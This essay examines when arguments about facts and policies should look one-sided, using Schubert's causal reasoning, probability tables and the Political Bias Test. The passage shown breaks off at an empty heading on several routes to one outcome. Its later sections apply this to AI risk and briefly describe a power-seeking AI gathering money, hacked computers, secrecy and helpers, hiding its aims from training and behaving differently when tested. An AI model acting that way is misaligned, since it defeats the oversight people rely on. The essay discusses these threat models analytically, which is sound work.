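The essay grew out of a disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1996), in *The "Would Have Banned" Label*, proposed that regulators should lose the power to ban products that harm only the people who use them. They would instead put a warning on these products, perhaps a skull and crossbones, meaning "we would have banned this if we could". Hanson thought rational consumers would be no worse off, because they would learn as much from the label as from a ban if the regulators were good at their job, and could ignore the regulators if they were bad at it. In a later version of the idea, special shops would sell the banned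 goods.

Yudkowsky replied that some poor, honest and badly educated mother of five would go into one of these shops, buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis, and die. He meant this only as a prediction that any sane person should accept, whatever they thought of the shops, but some people took it as an argument for regulation. A supporter could agree that the woman would die and still want the shops, believing that regulators abuse their power or that her freedom matters more.

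Yudkowsky argues that we should rarely find strong evidence on both sides of a question of fact, because strong evidence for a claim is something we would be much more likely to see if the claim were true than if it were false. A policy, by contrast, is an action with many consequences, which need not all be good or all be bad. Yet people often argue as though they were all one or the other. He blames partisanship, which leads people to treat arguments as soldiers, so that admitting a drawback of their own policy feels like betraying their side. As a result, they greatly overestimate how far the balance of arguments favors their policy.

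He describes two ways to deny that the mother's death forces a tradeoff. One is to change the facts, for example by claiming that regulators can learn to act rationally and in consumers' interests, so that regulation would have no drawbacks. The other is to change the morality. Some libertarians would say that anyone who ignores a clear warning deserves what she gets, which would mean the shops have no drawbacks. Changing the facts resembles what Liu and Ditto later found in their death-penalty experiment. Changing the morality is harder to detect, because a person can do it without saying anything false about the world.

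Admitting a cost can also improve a policy. In *Paternalism Is About Bias*, Hanson noted that many of his critics wanted to protect people of very low intelligence, and asked whether they would accept the shops if customers needed a minimum IQ. This rule may be a bad one, but it addresses the harm the critics were worried about, and someone who denied that harm would have had no reason to think of the rule.

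### Why evidence agrees and consequences need not

Yudkowsky asserts that facts and policies differ in this way but does little to explain why. In 2014 the philosopher Stefan Schubert suggested that they differ because a fact causes the evidence for it, whereas the rightness of a policy does not cause the arguments for it.

We can draw natural selection as a point with arrows leading to the things it would produce, such as fossils of extinct species, a genetic code that all life shares, embryos that look alike across species, and animals that fit their own peculiar niches. Because natural selection is a common cause of all this evidence, finding one piece makes natural selection more likely, which makes it more likely that we will find the others.

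Suppose a theory starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and each test has a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result if the theory is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. The first test then has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the theory. If it does, the theory's probability rises to 75 per cent, and so does the chance that the second test will be favourable. After two favourable results, the theory's probability is 90 per cent and the chance of a third is 84 per cent. A true theory should therefore produce a long run of favourable results, so such a run is no sign of bias or fraud.

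This depends on the evidence being strong. If each test gave the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, ten tests of a true theory would on average produce six results in its favour and four against. Many factual questions are like this, including how life on Earth began, where scientists still weigh evidence for and against several theories. So factual debates should look one-sided only when people have gathered good evidence, and an honest account of a harder question may be quite mixed.

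Legalising marijuana also has arrows leading from it, to fewer arrests, lower costs for police and courts, and more tax revenue. Another arrow leads to more people using the drug, and from there to more enjoyment, more psychiatric illness and more (or possibly fewer) road deaths. The drawing has the same shape as the one for natural selection, but here we ask whether each effect is welcome rather than whether it is what the theory predicts. Finding that legalisation saves the police money does not make it more likely to reduce road deaths.

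Some of the consequences affect one another, but often in ways that strengthen the case on both sides. Someone who learns that legalisation would lead many more people to use marijuana should expect both more enjoyment and more illness, whereas a one-sided package would pair larger benefits with smaller harms, or the reverse.

The marijuana example comes from *Marijuana*, a review by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014). He wrote it after working under a liberal docter who strongly opposed any relaxation of the law, and admitted he had forgotten that "the Universe was allowed to contain negative consequences for legalizing drugs". His findings were mixed. American police made about 700,000 marijuana arrests a year, and enforcement cost governments about $2 billion. But only about 16,000 people were in prison solely for marijuana offences, far fewer than campaigners suggested.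 He expected legalisation to increase adult use by 25 to 50 per cent. Heavy use from an early age probably lowered IQ, possibly by up to eight points, and the drug might raise the risk of psychosis by up to 40 per cent, if it raised it at all.

The largest item was traffic. Alexander had expected road deaths to fall as people switched from alcohol to marijuana, which made legalisation look slightly beneficial overall. Five years later, in *Marijuana: An Update*, he reported that insurance claims and police reports from states that had legalised the drug pointed to an increase in crashes of about 5 per cent. Nationwide, that would mean about 1,800 extra deaths a year, enough to make the overall balance slightly negative. He stressed that his model was very rough, but he changed the one estimate on which he had new data and revised his verdict accordingly. A person prone to belief overkill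 would first turn against legalisation and then decide that the arrests had never mattered much.

### Explanations with many factors

Schubert went on to argue that some questions of fact should not look one-sided either. His example was Jared Diamond's book *Guns, Germs and Steel*, which explains why farming first arose in the Fertile Crescent, a region of the Middle East. Diamond wanted to show that the reason was geographical luck and had nothing to do with the biology of the people who lived there. He gives eight advantages:

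- many wild plants with big seeds
- plants growing in large stands, so that their value was obvious
- many plants able to pollinate themselves
- a high proportion of annual plants
- a great variety of species
- a wide range of elevations
- many large mammals suitable for domestication
- a hunter-gatherer life that was not very attractive by comparison

He gives the Fertile Crescent no disadvantages and, by Schubert's rough count, eight advantages. By the same count, no region outside Eurasia does better than about five advantages to three disadvantages.

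The start of farming is a fact, but it did not cause the eight advantages. They came first and contributed to it, so the arrows run from the many factors to the single outcome. Schubert argued that without a common cause there is no reason to expect eight factors to favour the same place, and that such a perfect score is better explained by bias in the person keeping it. (How unlikely a perfect score would be is a matter of calculation, which the next section takes up.)

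Some of Diamond's factors have common causes. A climate with long, dry summers favours annual plants that put their energy into large seeds, and a wide range of elevations supports a greater variety of species. Schubert accepted that some of the factors go together, but tentatively replied that one would then have to explain why a single cause helped farming in so many ways and hindered it in none. This reply seems too strong. If climate accounts for three or four of the advantages, Diamond has perhaps four or five separate considerations, and agreement among four or five is much less surprising than agreement among eight.

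A historian can also arrive at such a list innocently, by starting from something that happened and writing down earlier conditions that made it more likely. Every item may be true, and the list is then false only if the historian claims it is complete. The region where farming began first probably did have more than its share of advantages, since advantages make an early start more likely.

Schubert thought readers deserved the opposing factors all the same, especially any that were stronger than the weakest ones on the list. He compared Diamond to a Swedish football commentator. In 2012 Manchester City won the English league on goal difference, thanks to a goal in the 94th minute of the last match, and the commentator gave four or five reasons why City were better than Manchester United. If City had been better in so many respects, they should have won by far more. The close result was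 evidence that United had advantages the commentator left out.

Researchers have since tested another of Diamond's claims, that innovations spread faster across Eurasia because the continent runs from east to west. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology reported in 2024 that environmental barriers influenced the spread of culture but did not consistently favour Eurasia. This suggests that a historian who looked for geographical disadvantages might find some, though it does not bear directly on the eight factors.

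Another objection is that an outcome cannot have many large, independent influences. *The piranha problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2021) collects theorems that show this. Its title compares such influences to piranhas, which would eat one another if many were kept in the same tank. In one of its examples, a famous experiment that later researchers failed to reproduce, students walked away 13 per cent more slowly after reading words associated with old age. If 100 unnoticed stimuli each had an independent effect of that size, people would regularly walk at nearly double or half their normal speed for no apparent reason.

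The square of a factor's correlation with an outcome is the share of the outcome's variation that the factor accounts for. When factors are uncorrelated with one another, these shares add up to at most 1. Eight equal factors can therefore account for at most one eighth each, which limits each factor's correlation with the outcome to about 0.35, the square root of one eighth. To apply this to Diamond, we have to imagine many versions of the Earth with different geography and ask how well each factor would predict whether farming began in the Fertile Crescent.

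A similar limit holds for information. If eight places were equally likely to be the birthplace of farming, identifying the right one would take three bits, or three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. If eight independent factors contributed equally, each could supply only 0.375 bits.

A correlation of 0.35 is weak, so Diamond cannot claim that eight independent factors each had a strong influence. He can still claim that they settled the matter together, since each could account for an eighth of the variation in the outcome. The factors could be individually stronger if they were related. Tosh and colleagues prove a theorem which implies that eight factors could each have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome only if their correlations with one another averaged at least 0.42, ignoring sign. So a writer with a long list of causes cannot claim both that each was powerful and that they were independent.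 Eight causes are also unlikely to be equally important. One or two of them probably accounted for most of the total, as road accidents did in Alexander's calculation.

Schubert's example shows that whether we should expect one-sided arguments depends more on the direction of causation than on the line between fact and policy. Once we have decided how much we value lives, money and freedom, whether legalisation does more good than harm is itself a factual question. But the answer is the sum of the consequences, not their cause, so some may well favour legalisation while others count against it. The same is true of any outcome that results from many separate factors.

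### Objections to the maxim

One objection to the maxim is that most conceivable policies are one-sided. This is true, but it supports a narrower form of the maxim, because people rarely debate or even notice one-sided choices. Nobody campaigns for a sack of potatoes to make the government's decisions, and people do not notice choosing to put their socks on before their shoes. A programmer who wants code that is both fast and easy to read discards any version that is slower and harder to read than another, and can then gain speed only by giving up clarity. Similarly, if the public has already rejected every policy that is worse than some alternative in all respects, the remaining choices must involve trade-offs, whether or not the considerations are independent.

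People do not always reject bad options so efficiently, however. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and for most diseases this only did harm. People may also disagree about a policy because one side is wrong about the facts, so the maxim works better as a presumption than as a law. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *[SEQ RERUN] Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, policy questions should "only rarely" appear one-sided to an objective observer, which is a more cautious claim than the title makes. Someone who believes that a policy has no drawbacks should check for them, but may be right.

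People can also abuse the maxim to demand false balance. Yudkowsky anticipated this and warned against the supposedly wise habit of settling halfway between whichever two positions get the most airtime. Some policies have far more benefits than costs, and if none did, we could never choose between them. The maxim concerns whether a policy has costs, not how large they are, so someone can acknowledge a cost without calling the decision close. One reader of the essay, for example, noted that thousands of people die in motorcycle accidents every year but still opposed banning motorcycles.

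Honesty can also be a disadvantage in a debate. Another reader, Hal, agreed that advocates should recognise facts that hurt their side, but doubted that they had to announce them in public. If only one side does so, the audience hears an unbalanced case. Hal also thought the audience had reasonably assumed that Yudkowsky supported regulation, since people who mention a policy's cost usually oppose the policy. Yudkowsky answered that he neither favoured nor really opposed it. Hal's point is good, and it fits the political motive that Jervis found among supporters of the test ban. The maxim is therefore a better guide to what people should believe, or say among colleagues, than to what they should put in a campaign leaflet.

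### Predicting an AI catastrophe and deciding what to do

Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, but the evidence need not all favour one answer, because a catastrophe that has not happened cannot have caused any evidence yet. If it comes, it will result from many separate technical and political factors, which makes it more like the origin of farming than like natural selection. A forecaster should expect some of these factors to raise the risk and others to lower it, unless they share a cause or any one of several routes would be enough to produce the disaster.

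Diamond could reasonably list only the factors that helped farming begin, because we know that it did. Someone predicting whether something will happen also needs to consider the factors against it. Climate scientists, for instance, take account of global dimming, the cooling effect of particles that block sunlight, because a forecast that left it out would misjudge how strongly other causes are warming the planet. Both pessimists and optimists about AI risk should likewise be able to name factors that make a catastrophe more likely and factors that make one less likely.

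This does not mean either of them should put the probability near 50 per cent. A pessimist can think companies will take the danger seriously and still put the risk at 90 per cent, if she believes the control problem is too hard for them to solve.

Some narrower questions about AI do resemble the one about natural selection. One is whether a particular system behaves differently when it detects that humans are testing it. The answer is a fact about the present, and it affects what researchers will find. As good tests accumulate, the results should increasingly favour one answer. But if the system hides the difference well, most tests will give much the same result whether or not the difference exists, and the evidence will stay weak.

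The forecast also depends partly on policy. *doom as a bad method not a utopia*, a post on the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, points out that people who estimate the chance of disaster usually mean the chance on the current trajectory, and it is often unclear whether that includes our own response. Two people could agree completely about the technology and the value of regulation, yet give very different estimates because one expects governments to act and the other does not. Someone can also think a catastrophe is likely and that governments would make it more likely.

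The maxim applies directly to AI policy questions, such as whether to pause development, regulate it, or let companies publish their models' weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Publishing them lets independent researchers study a model's internals and small firms adapt it to their needs, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. The benefits and the danger come from the same feature, so evidence that people can easily modify a model should make both seem larger.

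The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn applied the maxim to AI in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), a set of short stories about regulation going wrong. In one, a safety researcher suspects a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work on a minor flaw in its face recognition because the law requires a fix. In another, regulators refuse computing power to a small group doing harmless safety research while approving requests from large companies and arms manufacturers. In others, a strict American ban drives research to less careful countries, or a licensing law eliminates freely available models and leaves their market to the biggest firms. The stories are illustrations, not evidence that any of this will happen. 1a3orn grants that open models have disadvantages and that some of the stories could not come true together.

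Opponents of regulation can be just as one-sided. CSET's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside* summarises an article by Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They describe technology companies and investors who warn that safety rules would stifle innovation and let China take the lead, while playing down AI's current and possible future harms. How much damage a rule would do is a separate question from how serious a danger it addresses. A company could consistently hold that the danger is serious and that the proposed rule would do too much damage, though acknowledging the danger would make the argument harder to win.

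It is easy to admit in general terms that a policy has drawbacks, but more useful to name the circumstances in which it would fail. One commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* insisted that people who want to regulate AI already admit that regulation often misfires, and want to try it because they think the alternative is worse. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that he had seen little sign of them thinking about how regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of their own regulator, might increase the risk of extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who takes the danger from AI seriously, is more specific in *We're Not Ready*. He says he would tentatively oppose a pause if it rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn, was patchily enforced, and had no effect on progress in hardware or algorithms.

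## How often independent considerations should all agree

Schubert doubted that eight separate factors would all have favoured farming in the Fertile Crescent. How surprising such agreement is depends on the number of factors and how likely each one is to be favourable. If each of *n* independent considerations favours a policy with probability *q*, the probability that they all favour it is *qⁿ*. When *q* is one half, this is 1 in 4 for two considerations and 1 in 256 for eight.

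| Chance that each consideration favours the policy | Chance that all eight do | Average number in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 7.2 |

A policy with a 90 per cent chance of winning on each of the eight considerations will lose on at least one more often than not. The chance on each would have to be about 92 per cent for the policy to have an even chance of winning on all eight.

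The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the considerations. An advocate of legalising marijuana could list savings for the police, the courts and the prisons separately, but all three come from fewer arrests. If Diamond's eight advantages amount to five separate ones, and each had an even chance of going the way it did, the probability that all five would do so is 1 in 32, which is unusual but not astonishing.

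### Choosing policies because they are good

A person may support a policy because she looked at all the considerations and most of them favoured it. If so, we should expect her list of considerations to lean one way.

Someone who weighs independent considerations should usually find that some of them count against the policies she supports. Suppose there are eight equally important considerations, each equally likely to favor or oppose a policy, and she supports only policies that at least five favor. Of the 256 equally likely combinations, 93 meet that standard: 56 with exactly five in favor, 28 with six, 8 with seven, and 1 with all eight. All eight considerations should therefore agree for only 1 in 93 of the policies she supports. On average, about 5.5 considerations favor a policy she supports and 2.5 oppose it.

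She could be choosier and support only the best of 20 policies. The chance that at least one of the 20 wins on all eight considerations is about 7.5 per cent, and the best one will usually win on six or seven. She would need to compare about 177 policies to have an even chance of finding one that wins on all eight, and few debates offer close to that many different options.

These figures assume that all the considerations are equally important, which they rarely are. Suppose instead that one of them outweighs the other seven combined. A policy is then worth supporting whenever it wins that one, and it still has even odds of winning each of the others. Such a policy wins all eight only 1 time in 128 and wins 4.5 on average, so a good policy will quite often lose more considerations than it wins. Counting the considerations a policy wins therefore cannot show whether it is good.

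A related mistake is to believe that one option is the best by several different standards. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, call this *suspicious convergence*. For example, a keen cyclist might claim that cycling is the most enjoyable, fastest, cheapest and safest way to get to work. If there are 20 options and the standards are unrelated, the option that is best by one standard has a 1 in 20 chance of being best by another, and a 1 in 400 chance of being best by two others.

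Standards are often related, but this makes them agree on the best option less often than one might expect. Pupils who do well in physics tend to do well in French, yet the best pupil in a school at physics is seldom also the best at French. If two standards have a correlation of 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the better of two options by one standard is also the better by the other two times in three. With more options, the same one is less likely to come top by both standards. The cyclist would be more believable if she said that cycling was the most enjoyable option, fairly cheap, and somewhat more dangerous than the bus.

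### What a common cause changes

The calculations so far assume that the considerations are independent. Suppose instead that all eight depend partly on whether the agency running the policy is competent, since a competent agency would make the policy cheaper, quicker, fairer and so on. The agency has a 50% chance of being competent, and each consideration favours the policy with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it is not.

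Each consideration still favours the policy 60 per cent of the time overall, so someone who looked at them one by one would notice no difference. But the chance that all of them favour it is now 21.5 per cent, the average of 43 per cent and almost zero. That is nearly 13 times the 1.7 per cent for independent considerations. The link does not have to be very strong to have this effect. In this example, the correlation between any two considerations is only 0.375.

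In almost all the cases where every consideration favours the policy, the agency is competent. Someone who claims that everything favours the policy should therefore be able to name the fact that explains the agreement, so that other people can check it. In the debate over AI risk, the speed of progress might explain why some of the considerations agree.

### From the pattern to the person

A listener can use these figures to estimate the chance that someone is biased if he claims that all eight considerations support his view. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people who discuss a policy are biased, that a biased person makes this claim 60 per cent of the time, whatever the facts are, and that unbiased people report what they find.

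Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people are biased, and that 120 of those 200 say every consideration favours the policy. If the considerations are independent and each favours the policy 60 per cent of the time, only about 13 of the 800 unbiased people will say the same. So about 90 per cent of the people who say this are biased (120 out of 133). If the considerations share a common cause, about 172 of the unbiased people say it, and the biased share falls to about 41 per cent (120 out of 292).

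All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of people are biased about a given policy or how often biased people say that every consideration favors the same side. The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance of bias if considerations are independent | Chance of bias with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 41% |
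| Only 5% of people are biased | 65% | 13% |
| Biased people report a clean sweep 30% of the time | 82% | 26% |
| People speak up only for policies that win at least five considerations | 84% | 27% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since we mostly hear about a policy's merits from its supporters. In every row, bias is the more likely explanation if the considerations are independent, but not if they share the common cause. So before accusing someone of bias, it is more useful to look for a common cause than to argue about exactly how many people are biased.

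Honest mistakes do not explain why someone would count every consideration in a policy's favour. If each of eight independent considerations has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the policy, all eight will favour it about 1.7 per cent of the time. An unbiased person who misjudges one in five at random will count each one in its favour 56 per cent of the time, and all eight only about 1 per cent of the time, so her mistakes make her list look more mixed.

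A person who reports a mixed picture is less likely to be biased. Under the original assumptions, the chance of bias falls from 20 per cent to 9 per cent if the considerations are independent, and to 11 per cent if they share the common cause. An advocate who knows this can concede something trivial to look fair, so it matters whether the concession weakens his argument.

### Unanimous witnesses

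Agreement can be suspicious even among pieces of evidence about a single fact, where we would normally expect it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a police line-up, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from six people. Drawing on an experiment with a simulated crime, the paper assumes that a witness will identify the suspect 52 per cent of the time if he is guilty and about 13 per cent if he is innocent. It also assumes that 1 line-up in 100 is badly run, for example because the suspect looks different from everyone else or the staff steer witnesses towards him. In such a line-up, each witness picks him 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty.

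Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone sees the line-up. If three witnesses all pick him, the probability of guilt rises to about 94 per cent. Each further witness who agrees lowers it, to about 59 per cent by the tenth and about 52 per cent by the thirteenth, so no number of unanimous witnesses can bring it to 95 per cent. If only 1 line-up in 10,000 is badly run, the probability peaks at five witnesses and is still lower after ten than after three.

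This happens because witnesses are unreliable. Even if the suspect is guilty, ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick him only about once in 700 times. At a badly run line-up, they would all pick him 35 per cent of the time. Bad line-ups are rare, but this difference is large enough that a unanimous identification is more likely to have come from a bad line-up than a fair one.

A long run of favourable results doesn't suggest bias when the tests are accurate, as with the scientific theories in the last section. The witnesses' agreement is suspicious because people with their error rate should disagree more often.

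The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, normally used 23 judges for capital crimes and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. The Talmud explains that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues suggest that the rule also makes statistical sense. They borrow estimated error rates from modern juries and suppose that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95 per cent of the time. If 1 trial in 100 is biased, a unanimous vote to convict implies only about a 59 per cent chance of guilt. They acknowledge that real judges talk to one another and so do not vote independently. This would make unanimity more common in fair trials too, which weakens the case for the rule.

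In the line-up, the probability of guilt falls back towards its starting point of 50 per cent, but not below it. Learning that the line-up was rigged makes the identifications worthless, but it doesn't make the suspect more likely to be innocent than at the start. Similarly, a biased advocate's verdict, such as the Atomic Energy Commission's assurances about fallout, is usually no evidence either way.

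Gunn and colleagues illustrate an exception with a Roman pot made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory tests the clay for a trace element typical of Britain, but a few potters added the element themselves, which makes the test useless on their pots. A long run of positive results suggests that the pot is one of theirs. If 80 per cent of such pots came from Britain, those results would still be evidence that the pot is British. Similarly, signs of bias are weak evidence against a policy if bad policies attract more biased advocates than good ones do, but someone would have to show that this is true.

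### Schubert on the structure of beliefs

Schubert applied similar reasoning to political opinions in *Reverse engineering of belief structures*. He imagines a debate about the minimum wage that depends on ten factual claims. If true, five would support having a minimum wage and five would count against it. An observer thinks the claims are independent and that each has about a 50 per cent chance of being true. Every supporter accepts the five claims that help their side and rejects the other five, while every opponent does the reverse.

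The chance that one side is right about everything is only 1 in 512. Because the two sides disagree about all ten claims, they must be making ten mistakes between them. Schubert concludes that both sides are probably biased. This is reasonable given the observer's estimates, but it depends on those estimates being right. If the ten claims all depended on how employers respond to higher wages, the pattern would be much less surprising.

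Schubert's other method avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. For example, most scientists agree that genetically modified food is safe, nuclear waste can be stored safely deep underground, human activity is warming the planet, and intelligent design is false. Suppose that Republicans tend to get the first two right and the last two wrong, while Democrats do the opposite. Ignorance alone would not produce that pattern, because ignorant people should make mistakes in both directions.

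In *Pro-Con-lists of arguments and onesidedness points*, Schubert proposed a website where people would rate the arguments for and against a policy. They would get a high "onesidedness" score if they rated all the arguments for their own view as good and all those against it as bad. He thought a high score would usually be due to bias, but accepted that occasionally all the arguments on one side really are bad. A reader pointed out that a high score could also arise because some arguments appeal only to people with a particular moral outlook. Someone who accepts Thomas Aquinas's theory of natural law, for example, will be persuaded by a whole group of related arguments that don't persuade a secular liberal. The site would therefore need to separate moral arguments from factual ones.

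Schubert found it especially hard to avoid the conclusion that someone is biased when they are one-sided in many different debates. The earlier figures support him. With the common cause, one clean sweep raises the chance of bias from 20 to 41 per cent, a second in an unrelated debate raises it to 66 per cent, and a third to 84 per cent. This assumes that each debate has its own common cause. If one general belief, such as a low opinion of government, affects how someone judges the facts in all three, the second and third clean sweeps add much less.

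### The Political Bias Test

Schubert and Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for improving reasoning, turned the method based on known answers into an online quiz, the Political Bias Test. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *How politically biased are you?*, the quiz starts with questions about a person's political views, followed by eighteen multiple-choice questions about the economy, the environment, crime and immigration. It gives separate scores for knowledge and bias. A person gets a high bias score if she is right mainly when the truth suits her politics, and a low one if she errs equally in both directions.

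Schubert announced the test in *Political Debiasing and the Political Bias Test*, and several readers thought its questions were ambiguous. One favoured nuclear power but did not know how to answer whether radioactive waste can be disposed of "safely", because it was unclear whether that covered people digging it up thousands of years from now. Another argued that in politics, a question about whether humans are warming the planet often also means "and should we take drastic action?" Someone who answers that implied question will seem wrong about the science.

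A more serious criticism concerned the choice of questions. One question relied on an index of charitable giving that ranked the United States level with Myanmar, which one reader took as proof that the index was worthless. Another reader compared the question to asking people to guess the race of the police officer and the suspect in a particular shooting. That question has a correct answer, but a test writer can make either liberals or conservatives look biased by picking an unusual case, because people who have never heard of the case will sensibly guess what is typical and be marked wrong.

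Readers also disagreed about the answer key, which often relied on expert consensus. One suspected that politics had shaped the consensus on some of these subjects. Asking what experts believe, instead of what is true, makes a question easier to mark, but it also reveals that answers are marked against expert opinion. Another reader, who was asked about global warming first, assumed that the whole quiz was about scientific consensus and spent the rest of it guessing what scientists thought.

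The test also has only eighteen questions. Suppose nine of the answers suit a person's politics and nine do not, and she has an even chance of getting each one right, with no bias. About 24 per cent of the time, she will still get at least three more right in one group than in the other. The test's list of the areas where a person is most prone to bias is even less reliable, because each area can have only four or five questions on average.

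Schubert agreed that he could have phrased some questions better and said he would have liked social scientists on the team. He and his colleagues had tested the questions on friends and paid online workers. He told the Institute for Futures Studies that the people who objected to being called biased usually held extreme views, and he thought they objected because they did not see their own bias. But some of the objections are valid regardless of who makes them. In the same interview, he said that people show less bias when they can earn money for correct answers, and that people who do not know an answer tend to guess in the direction of their opinions. Part of a high bias score may therefore come from guesses that the person does not really believe.

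The test is useful for prompting people to think about their own bias, which was Schubert's aim. It is too crude to diagnose bias in an individual, and the method would be hard to apply to AI risk, where most of the important questions don't have known answers yet.

### Values that come from facts

In 2016 Schubert wrote a longer paper on the argument, which he announced on LessWrong under the title *Identifying bias*. He argued that if a person's factual beliefs systematically support her values, she probably formed those beliefs in a biased way, especially if the facts are unrelated to each other. Readers asked how many political beliefs are unrelated, and suggested that a single factual belief might underlie many others. They also objected that people may get their values from their factual beliefs, rather than the other way round.

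Some people surely choose their position on a policy based on what they believe about its effects. Someone who concludes that minimum wages raise incomes without reducing employment has a good reason to support them. This explains why her position fits her factual beliefs, but not why those beliefs all favour the same side. If she had looked into ten unrelated claims, she would probably have found some that favoured the policy and some that didn't, and become a lukewarm supporter or opponent. The most enthusiastic supporters will tend to be people who found more in the policy's favour, but even the best of 20 policies is rarely favoured by every consideration.

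There is also experimental evidence that values influence factual beliefs. In a preregistered online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans, Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) found that people's values shifted their beliefs about facts, whereas paying people to distort their beliefs had no such effect. Liu and Ditto's essays on the death penalty had already produced a similar shift. Both results are averages, so they don't show how any particular person came to hold her views.

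One reader of Schubert's announcement sensibly suggested giving less weight to a person's opinion on a factual question if his politics would explain it. Believing in climate change is convenient for people who want more regulation, and denying it is convenient for people who want less. The reader recommended looking for people with less at stake, or for countries where the question is not political. He added that we should discount politically convenient opinions less than it first appears, since the facts may have shaped the person's politics.

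### What a biased person should doubt

In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip argues that a person who notices that her beliefs all point one way should become less confident in them. He cites Jervis and Baron on belief overkill. His example is a conservative Supreme Court justice who believes that judges should follow the plain original meaning of the law, whatever their politics. Whenever she works out what a law originally meant, it supports the ruling that a conservative would want. One such case might be a coincidence, but a long series of them would be hard to explain without bias.

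Worsnip argues that a convenient belief is evidence of motivated reasoning, which usually involves giving too much weight to the evidence on one side. So the justice has some reason to think her evidence is weaker than it seems. She should lower her confidence but need not give up the belief.

Other philosophers reject the last step. They hold that she should be as confident as her evidence warrants, and that if her legal arguments are good, they are still good when she learns that she had a motive to accept them. This is correct about the arguments, but it gives her little help, because she has to judge how good they are and bias would distort that judgement. Worsnip's view is more useful to people who cannot inspect their own reasoning directly.

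How much confidence a person should lose, and in which beliefs, depends on where the bias is likely to be. In *Suspiciously convenient belief*, Levy (2020) considers people who expect good consequences from whatever they think is morally right, even when they did not reach their moral view by considering consequences. He concludes that they should be less confident about the consequences. Similarly, a supporter of the test ban whose real concern was fallout might have studied the medical evidence carefully and have no special reason to doubt it. He should recheck his belief that the tests had no military value, because he had a motive to accept it and may never have looked into it.

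## When considerations may rightly all point one way

A person's beliefs about AI risk can reasonably all support one conclusion if a common cause links them, if someone or something is working to bring about the predicted outcome, or if any one of several routes would be enough to produce it. Both optimists and pessimists can use these defences, but each defence covers only part of a typical package of beliefs.

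### A common cause

How capable AI becomes affects many dangers at once. The research group AI Impacts has compiled ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival or its control over the future. The dangers include highly competent systems with goals of their own, people handing most decisions to software that decides better than they do, events moving too fast for anyone to control, and AI speeding up the invention of dangerous weapons. All four look worse if AI becomes much more capable than people, and milder if progress stalls. Someone who expects very capable AI can therefore worry about all of them without being biased, just as a competent agency in the earlier example made a policy better in many ways at once.

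Safeguards can also have a common cause of failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10 per cent if they always fail together. Dung and Mai checked seven methods of making AI safe against seven ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. For example, a sudden jump in capability could defeat several of them, and companies might skip any that made their products worse. So a pessimist who doubts most of the safeguards may still have judged each one fairly.

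But the same link also makes it more likely that every safeguard works. The chance that all ten work is 35 per cent if they are independent and 90 per cent if they either all work or all fail. A common cause can explain why someone's beliefs all favour one side, but not which side they should favour. The pessimist still has to show that the shared weakness is serious, and an optimist who trusts all ten safeguards can appeal to the same link.

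Greater capability can also reduce some dangers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) expects that by the time AI can seek power effectively, people will have much better ways of detecting and resisting it, some of which will use AI. A pessimist who counts only the ways capability helps the attacker leaves out some of the effects of this common cause.

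### An agent with a goal

Suppose one night a family is away, their alarm is off, their dog is asleep and a ladder is leaning against an open window. This would be a remarkable coincidence, unless a burglar chose the night, cut the alarm, drugged the dog and brought the ladder. An agent can deliberately make separate facts line up.

A power-seeking AI could do the same. Carlsmith lists things such a system might use, including money, hacked computers, secrecy, human helpers and political influence. The AI would look for whichever of these it could get, and might wait until it had enough before doing anything people would notice. A pessimist who expects several of these factors to favour the AI is therefore not just assuming that it will be lucky.

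This defence works only once the agent exists. It cannot explain why developers would build a hostile system or fail to notice its aims during training, unless an earlier system had already interfered. A pessimist needs separate reasons to believe those things.

The agent will also meet opposition, and it could fail even if it is better than people at many things. Carlsmith points out that an AI's skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its time. People and rival AI systems could get in its way, and some routes to power require laboratories or chip factories, which are slow to build and hard to hide.

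People are agents too, and most of them want to survive. They can strengthen whichever safeguard looks weakest, which gives optimists their own reason to expect separate factors to line up. If AI systems do tend to seek power, Carlsmith thinks people will probably catch and correct early ones, but he doubts this will be enough. Developers might train away the visible behaviour without changing the system's aims, more capable systems would be better at avoiding detection, and some companies or governments might carry on regardless. Whether this defence of one-sided arguments favours the pessimist or the optimist depends on which agents are stronger.

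### Several routes to the same outcome

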